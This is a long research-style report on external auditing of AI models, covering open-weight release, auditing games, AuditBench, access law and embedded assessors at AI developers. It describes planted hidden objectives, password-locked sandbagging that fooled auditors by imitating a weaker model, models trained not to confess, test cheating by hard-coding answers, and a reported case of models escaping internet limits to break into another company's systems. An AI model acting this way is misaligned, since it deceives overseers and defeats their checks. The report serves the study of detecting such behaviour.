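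These figures leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the strongest closed models may be larger. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading US models to step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned partly by imitating stronger models, which could explain why it does worse on this test than on popular benchmarks.

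Size is probably a bigger problem than time. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and Hossain and colleagues ran most of their tests on models of up to 8 billion weights. A finding from a small open model is therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how strong it is in other models. For example, emergent misalignment appeared in both GPT-4o and an open Qwen model, but much less often in Qwen.

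Methods carry over between models more easily than measurements, although an auditor must retrain a probe for each model. Differences in training between open and closed models may also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training on live feedback from their users. Experiments on open models can't reveal the side effects of training those models never received.

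### Open release as safety infrastructure

The case for open release is that it lets many people check and protect models without a developer's consent. Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, point out that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with a model's actual behaviour. Defenders can also run a model on their own machines during an attack instead of depending on a few providers. Several methods in this section and the previous one would hardly exist as public research without open weights.

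Many research projects could do without openly released weights. Services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric already let researchers run experiments on weights they don't hold, and a developer could offer the same for a closed model. This would be less useful to a hospital that must keep its data on site, or to a researcher the developer prefers not to admit. The host could also end the service, and OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning shows how quickly that can happen.

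The case against release is that it permanently gives attackers the same model, and the provider cannot cut off their access when they run it on their own machines. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Supporters reply that defenders gain the same abilities and that the largest models are expensive to run. Because of that expense, Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost argument is sound today but weakens as smaller models improve. The argument about defenders is weak in the Firefox case, because defenders had already written the fix and the danger came from the delay before it reached users.

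On balance, the case for release is convincing for models whose worst abilities are already widely available, and much weaker for a model that would be the first open model with a dangerous ability. To tell which kind it has, a developer needs to test a deliberately tampered version of the model, because some users will run one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests beforehand.

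## What auditors found when experiments varied their access

To learn whether deeper access uncovers more problems, researchers need models with known problems. They can create these in an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the audited model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. These habits all came from one hidden objective, to exploit the biases of the reward models that score replies during training.

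*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Their techniques included a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label. This is some evidence that access to internals helps, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. As Bricken, Wang and colleagues point out in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the same teams also can't repeat the audit with different access because they now know the answer.

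Agents built on language models can replay a game as often as necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents audit the same model with their method for turning activations into sentences. These agents found the hidden objective more often than agents without the method, and could do so without the model's training data, which agents in earlier work had needed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of only 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines.

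Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked on an open-weight recreation of the model. They trained a LoRA adapter that makes a model describe habits it learned in training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the objective behind them.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, hacking puzzles, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe.

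Two of the models were sandbaggers. Each was "password-locked", so it did worse unless the prompt contained a certain password. To prove that the model still had the ability, the trainers had to show that the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some test. The other three models were harmless, though the trainers could give them strange habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors also had a small Llama model they knew was harmless, for comparison.

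The auditors had the models' weights throughout. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, but they could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
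|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles; had Baobab's habits too | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

A verdict was correct if the auditors gave a sandbagger at least 90% or a harmless model at most 50%. In the first phase, they classified only Oak correctly out of five models. In the second, training access led them to classify Cedar and Maple correctly but Oak incorrectly. They gave both Maple and Oak 49% in that phase, which was wrong for Oak because it was a sandbagger and Maple was harmless. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the scores are very weak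 evidence about the effect of access, and the auditors' reasons for their verdicts are more informative.

Text methods failed because Cedar had learned to imitate the small Llama model, down to its token probabilities. In one question, the model had to count the musical instruments in a list of possessions that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one item, included the chairs as another, and answered 8. The small Llama model made similar mistakes and answered 6. Cedar's errors were ordinary for a weaker model, so a reader would see nothing suspicious in them. The auditors concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

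The auditors made the opposite mistake with Yew, a copy of the harmless Llama model padded with layers that did nothing. They expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and took its failures to be deliberate.

The auditors also tried 16 unusual system prompts, including Bible verses, because a sandbagger's score might jump when the prompt changed. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar. Since each model responded to different prompts, the auditors couldn't use the Llama model to decide how large a jump was suspicious.

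Text methods had worked better in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, where the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. One sandbagger had learned from a model told to do badly, and it sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

**Why probes gave false alarms.** The auditors trained deception probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, which the trainers had put into Baobab and Oak to set them off. Maple looked suspicious because the auditors had compared its scores with scores from a small set of ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a larger set after the game, Maple no longer stood out.

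Access to activations gave the auditors the right answer about Cedar, but they could not tell which signals to trust. They relied mainly on prompting and wrongly cleared Cedar.

In the second phase, the auditors trained the suspect model for many passes on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem from the test, and kept the version with the best score. On the tests where Cedar was sandbagging, this always raised its score above the level it reached with the password. One example can't teach a model much science or programming, so Cedar probably already had the ability, and the training moved it away from imitating a weak model.

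The auditors ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking puzzles in the same way. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training Oak on other tests had no such effect, so an auditor who suspects selective sandbagging has to train the model on the task in question.

A rise in score was still an imperfect sign of sandbagging, because harmless models improved too. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors continued to believe it was sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so any model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The size of the gain was also an unreliable sign, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points.

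An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is can avoid this difficulty by reporting its score after training, regardless of why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task to remove possible sandbagging, even where they can't detect it. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to. Such a model might perform well in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Open-ended work such as research may also lack correct demonstrations to train on.

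Two later papers tested Cedar and Oak again. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter made the two models report some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. The difference is real, but an auditor would need many replies and a good comparison group to use it. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked these and other models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three, and the 8B version on six. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often a harmless model of the same family would confess.

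### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four versions of the model, each trained differently, making 56 models in all.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs per model with each tool. Every model had a behaviour to find and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the results measure how often auditors find a behaviour but not how often they raise false alarms.

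With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has the model continue plain text outside the chat format from up to 100 varied openings that a helper model writes, raised this to 58.0%. A similar tool that has the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that supplies the first words of the model's reply reached 51.6%. Shenoy and colleagues report 44% for the best of the benchmark's tools that use the model's internals. One of those tools, which steers the model toward honesty, lowered success to 22.3%.

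The three leading tools don't need activations, but the auditor has to control the exact text that enters the model, including the markers between turns. An ordinary chat service doesn't allow this. A developer could offer this control without revealing anything about the model's internals.

Results depended heavily on how the models were taught the behaviour. Half were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the others on conversations that demonstrated it. All of them were then trained not to confess, some using only examples of good answers to probing questions and others also using confessions marked as bad.

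| Behaviour learned from | Training against confessing | Best text-based tool | Tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | 86.6% | 46.9% on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 82.6% | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Good examples | Modest gain over chat alone | About the same as chat alone (34%) |
| Demonstrations | Good and bad examples | At most 2.1 points above chat alone | 3.8 points below chat alone |

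The very high figures are probably due to the documents, since a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour may well reproduce one when it continues plain text. A flaw that arises by accident may not come with any such description. In the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often failed to improve the agent's results even when their output contained useful evidence of the behaviour. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. When it had to write its own openings for plain-text continuation, it didn't try the tool at all in two thirds of runs. The helper model wrote those openings for it, which explains much of the helper's benefit.

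Other tools distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, models often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases, the agent had a good clue but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

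Tools that use a model's internals made a large difference in some cases. For one group of models biased against AI regulation, auditors succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the text-based tools, they succeeded in 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools using internals helped, but auditors succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's message.

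A later adapter by Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% on the same benchmark, matching the best text-based tool. However, the adapter must first be trained on hundreds of related models.

**Models that explain themselves.** Access to a model's internals may appear to help only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that used hidden rules to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

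When a model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. This fits the argument that auditors need deeper access when they can't trust a model to explain itself, but the gain is small.

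### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these experiments depend on planted behaviours, and the way researchers plant them can affect the results in either direction. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read activations still did far better on some versions than on others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. Results from models with narrow extra training may therefore overstate how well these tools find real flaws.

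Damage from the training can have the opposite effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the *Pando* models they examined had lost some of their general ability to chat. They retrained 80 of these models on pairs of better and worse replies, which did less harm. The logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely words, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Some of the lens's poor results in *Pando* may therefore come from damage to the models.

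*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how far any of these gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. AuditBench's main results and both sandbaggers in the final game use Llama 3.3 70B, and the models in *Pando* and the submarine experiment have only one or two billion weights.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a weak investigator by current standards. A stronger agent would probably use its tools more often and follow up clues better, which could most help the tools that use internals, since their output is the hardest to interpret. It would probably also write better prompts. Rerunning AuditBench with a stronger agent would show which effect is larger. Until someone does, the ranking of tools is less reliable than the finding that some behaviours are much harder to uncover than others.

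### Finding, measuring and ruling out

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that text access is not enough for a rigorous audit. AuditBench seems to contradict them, since its best tools need only text. Specifying the purpose of the audit resolves much of the disagreement.

Text access is often enough to find a behaviour, and the evidence that access to internals adds much is mixed. But an auditor with access to internals can also use every text-based tool. When the agent did worse with an extra tool, it was because the agent used the tool poorly, and a better auditor could have ignored the tool. The results support trying text-based tools first, and looking at internals when a model's own explanations are missing or doubtful.

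The case for deeper access is much stronger when auditors want to measure an ability. In 160 person-hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, auditors failed to reveal Cedar's hidden ability, but training on one example revealed it. Casper and colleagues had cited hidden abilities as a reason to give auditors fine-tuning access. Auditors don't need activations or a copy of the weights for this method, so a developer could provide it through a fine-tuning service that accepts their examples and saves several checkpoints.

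Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest, in principle, when an auditor wants to rule out a failure. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. The model's internals might provide a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two groups differently. However, a classifier's failure may only mean that the auditor trained the wrong one.

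So far, the experiments provide little evidence that auditors can recognize a harmless model, even with deep access. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, auditors had the weights and still rated all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. AuditBench contains no harmless models, so it can't test this.

Its success rates do allow a rough estimate of how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has such a behaviour after a clean audit is:

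0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

At the 22.2% success rate of AuditBench's hardest group, it would be 8%, barely lower than before the audit.

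## Rules and technical arrangements for giving outsiders deeper access

Auditors in the sandbagging game fine-tuned a model to expose a hidden ability. Doing the same to a closed model requires the developer's agreement. No law in the EU, California or New York entitles auditors or researchers to such access, though the European Commission can demand it for its own investigations.

### What the law lets outsiders demand

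Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or if the model may pose risks on a European scale. The Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An auditor can get this legally backed access only by working for the regulator on a case the regulator has chosen. The power is only four months old. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates it from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *AI advisory forum* page gives the same date for the start of enforcement.

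Deployers have a narrower right under the Act. When a company builds on a developer's model, the developer must give it documentation of what the model can and can't do. If the advisory firm from earlier sections operated in the EU, it could ask for documentation of the model's known limitations, but not for log-probabilities or a version without filters.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company could apparently comply by reporting that none did. However, the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so an evaluator benefits from persuading a developer to include terms of access in it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes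 effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but gives evaluators no right to test a model.

Even governments often rely on developers' agreement to get deeper access. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute asks developers for, including fine-tuning, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the results of internal tests. UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules note in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

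### The Code of Practice and the meaning of "appropriate"

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are general, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The developer can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

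Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should have "adequate" access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive information such as training data and past test results, again only "as appropriate". They also need enough computing power and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

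The Code gives 20 business days as an example of the testing time for most evaluations, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of that time. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, almost a year before the Commission had any enforcement powers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

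The Code also leaves some doubt about who counts as independent. An evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, but it is unclear how this applies to an evaluator whose main income comes from the developer's fees. The European Commission has invited specialists to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

According to the Code's glossary, a measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three Access Levels to these phrases:

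| Access level | Matching phrase in the Code | Where they think it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: text, with reasoning traces and reduced safeguards | "best practice" | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2: adds log-probabilities and fine-tuning | "the state of the art" | Releases with a large jump in ability |
| AL3: adds activations and gradients | "more innovative" | Releases that depend on the evaluation's results, or cases where privacy tools make this access safe |

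This is their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others are possible. They treat AL1 as the minimum, which may be too lenient. The glossary's phrases describe ways of achieving a purpose rather than levels of access. Under the first recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that basis, AL2 would often be the minimum.

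The rules on drawing out a model's abilities support the stricter reading. They require evaluations to minimise the risk of sandbagging with techniques that are at least state-of-the-art, such as fine-tuning. Given the results of the sandbagging game, it is hard to see how an evaluator could do this well with text access alone.

Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but it is voluntary, so it mainly serves as a starting point for negotiations. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It also recommends that they receive system prompts, internal results and information on known vulnerabilities where relevant.

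The forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when a model's users can fine-tune it. This makes sense for measuring what users could do, but it makes evaluators' access depend on a commercial decision. Customers can't fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra, so the recommendation would not help an auditor who wants to fine-tune it to test for sandbagging.

### Three ways to work on a model without taking the weights

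A developer can grant deep access without handing over its weights. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What an auditor can run | What the developer can see | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Approved operations, such as probes, steering and fine-tuning | Every request and result, unless the system hides them | Facts about the model that the returned numbers reveal; the auditor's test questions |
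| Secure enclave | A program that both sides have approved | The program and the agreed results, but not the test questions | Information hidden in the results; data exposed by physical attacks or by timing |
| Supervised room | Almost anything, including experiments devised on the spot | Screens, files and logs | Whatever auditors remember or write down; their test questions |

Suppose an auditor uses a research interface to train a probe that tests whether a closed model recognises when it is being tested. The auditor sends labelled prompts and instructions for training the probe. The developer's server checks the auditor's temporary account and confirms that each operation is on the approved list. It then runs the model, trains the probe on the same server and returns one score per token, without releasing the activations.

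The developer can also cap how much data an auditor exports. If a layer has 5,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, that is 10 KB per token, while a probe's score is two bytes. With a limit of 1 GB a day, the auditor could export raw activations from one layer for 100,000 tokens, or scores for 500 million. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each is 1 TB, so even an auditor who found a way to read the weights would need 1,000 days to copy them out. The cap does little to protect small secrets, such as the model's width, which log-probabilities can reveal.

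Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that keeps a copy could train its next model on them, and later scores would mean little. The European Commission's Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but evaluators have no easy way to check whether they comply. Writing new questions for each model is safer, but it takes more time than a one-week test allows.

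**Secure enclave.** Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluations need to protect both sides' secrets, and they consider hardware and cryptography that could do so. An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. Both sides first inspect the test program. After the hardware confirms the program's fingerprint, as in the earlier checks on which model answered, the developer releases the key to its encrypted weights and the auditor releases the key to its encrypted questions. The program runs the test and sends out only the agreed results.

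This works best for a fixed test with sensitive questions, such as a government's questions about biological weapons. It is poorly suited to an investigation, because the two sides have to inspect the program again whenever the auditor wants to follow up on an unexpected result. Charnock and colleagues note that existing enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. A program could be designed to hide information about the weights in the last digits of its scores, so the developer should have the results rounded.

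In a **supervised room**, the auditor works at the developer's site on one of its computers, with no internet connection. Staff check the auditor's background and escort them during the visit, and the computer records which files they open. The auditor can use gradients, write a new loss function or change plans halfway through. The developer can also use the room to show documents it would not send out, such as internal test reports or a breakdown of the training data.

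The developer sees most of the auditor's work during a visit, so this arrangement protects the test questions least. It also takes the most staff time. Access ends with the visit, whereas auditors placed inside companies keep it for longer.

A thorough audit could use all three. Auditors would run most experiments through the interface, submit secret questions to an enclave, and read the most sensitive documents in a room.

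### Vetted users and independent researchers

Most deployers and academics will never have an audit contract, but some can apply for reduced safeguards. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how the programme vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models for defensive work. A security company could use such a model to look for flaws in its customers' software, and a researcher could measure the model's hacking ability with fewer refusals interfering.

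The users still have only text access, so they can't train a probe or use fine-tuning to check for sandbagging. The programme is also limited to cybersecurity. The toxicologists whose questions Claude Fable 5 passed to a weaker model would need a similar programme for biology.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programs that give researchers free credit to use the companies' ordinary interfaces. Researchers can use the credit to collect larger samples, but it doesn't give them deeper access.

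Signatories of the European Commission's Code have promised more for models already on the market. Measure 3.5 commits them to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' reasoning traces. They must also publish criteria for choosing among applicants. A selected researcher could run worst-case capability tests and study how well the traces reveal misbehaviour. But no particular applicant has a right to be selected, and the promise doesn't cover models that are no riskier than ones already assessed.

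Someone who tests a public chatbot without an agreement also risks losing their account or even being sued, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, as jailbreak tests do. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing and that company policies often discouraged it. The brief recommends a safe harbour, which would protect people who do such research in good faith. This protection has to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since a researcher whose account is closed can't finish the test.

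The Code includes a limited safe harbour for evaluators who receive access under Measure 3.5. Signatories may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and they must follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The safe harbour doesn't appear to cover researchers who test a product uninvited.

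A safe harbour makes adversarial prompting, filter testing and publication safer for outsiders, but it doesn't give them a deeper level of access. These activities need only text access.

### Developers' objections and the replies

Developers worry most about theft. In a framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rate how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Google supported the work, and 39 experts contributed. They rate the risk of theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals. They rate permission to change the internals as the highest risk overall, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

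A backdoor affects later users only if the altered model reaches them, so the danger largely disappears if auditors fine-tune a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards. Sandboxed fine-tuning is among the framework's recommended controls. A dishonest auditor could still use the copy to plan a cyberattack, but they could do the same with the helpful-only models that developers already lend to evaluators. The high rating is therefore a weak reason to refuse the kind of fine-tuning that worked in the sandbagging game.

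Known incidents don't suggest that auditors are the main danger either. In the framework's closest example to an audit, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, and the complete weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. None of the three arrangements requires sending out the weights. Other examples involve a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and attackers who stole a chatbot supplier's login tokens. Companies disclose few incidents, so this record is incomplete.

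Stolen logins are probably the more realistic threat, since a small evaluator may have weaker security than the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and checks for accounts that should have been closed. These measures cost little and don't restrict what an auditor can test.

They also recommend that developers log sessions and review patterns in the queries, which conflicts with the evaluator's need for privacy, whereas the Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing test runs without permission. Developers and evaluators could agree to log the type and volume of each operation but not its content. These logs would expose an attempt to copy the model through millions of queries while keeping the evaluator's questions private.

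An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Confidentiality agreements help, and so does giving each person only the information their task requires. For example, an auditor who measures a model's hacking ability after fine-tuning doesn't need to know its architecture. Developers have a stronger reason to withhold details of the training data, which a competitor could copy.

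Outside tests also take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using common standards to shorten negotiations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* that AI still has no universally recognised framework for secure outside assessments, while nuclear energy has international guidelines. Developers can avoid some of the delay by letting evaluators start on an earlier snapshot of the model.

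Another argument for deeper access is that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's own staff. The European Commission's Code lists the same access, information and time for internal and external evaluation teams. If a company's employees need activations to check a model for sandbagging, outsiders who verify the employees' conclusion need them too, or they have to take the most important part of the evidence on trust.

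Unlike employees, outside evaluators may also work for a developer's competitors, which matters for security. This is mainly a reason to vet and supervise them carefully. The Code already requires background checks for employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, and developers can apply the same checks to auditors.

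## Assessors working inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let a few vetted auditors work on company premises, with some of the access that employees have. These embedded assessments can cover what nobody can test through an interface, such as how a developer trains a model and how its staff use it before release.

### Why auditors moved inside

During internal tests in 2026, some of OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

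Until recently, most outside auditors tested a model shortly before its public release. By then, the company may already have used a misaligned model internally for months, during which the model could have escaped oversight or tampered with its successor's training. Tests of the final model are also less informative because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

The risk depends on company practice as well as on the model. Suppose a developer's monitor catches 95% of harmful actions by its internal AI agents but covers only 60% of their sessions, and staff review half of the alarms. If harm is equally likely in every session, staff learn of 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 29%, of the harmful actions. An auditor who has access only to the model can't find out how many sessions are monitored or how many alarms are reviewed.

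METR began assessing companies as well as models in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw reasoning traces and private information about how they used and monitored AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

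Charnock and colleagues also expect on-site work to be more secure, since the developer controls the building and the computers. METR's experience supports this. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Under the proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI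 and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that wording, a company could fulfil the accord by partnering with an auditor and offering only text access, which is much less than Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

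### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The six evaluators have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

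A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research and METR had worked with OpenAI before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's policy on payment comes from its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A dash marks a term that the comparison leaves out.

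| Assessor | Staff and duration | Systems open to them, and limits | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | None | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | – | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
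| METR at OpenAI | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline | None | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
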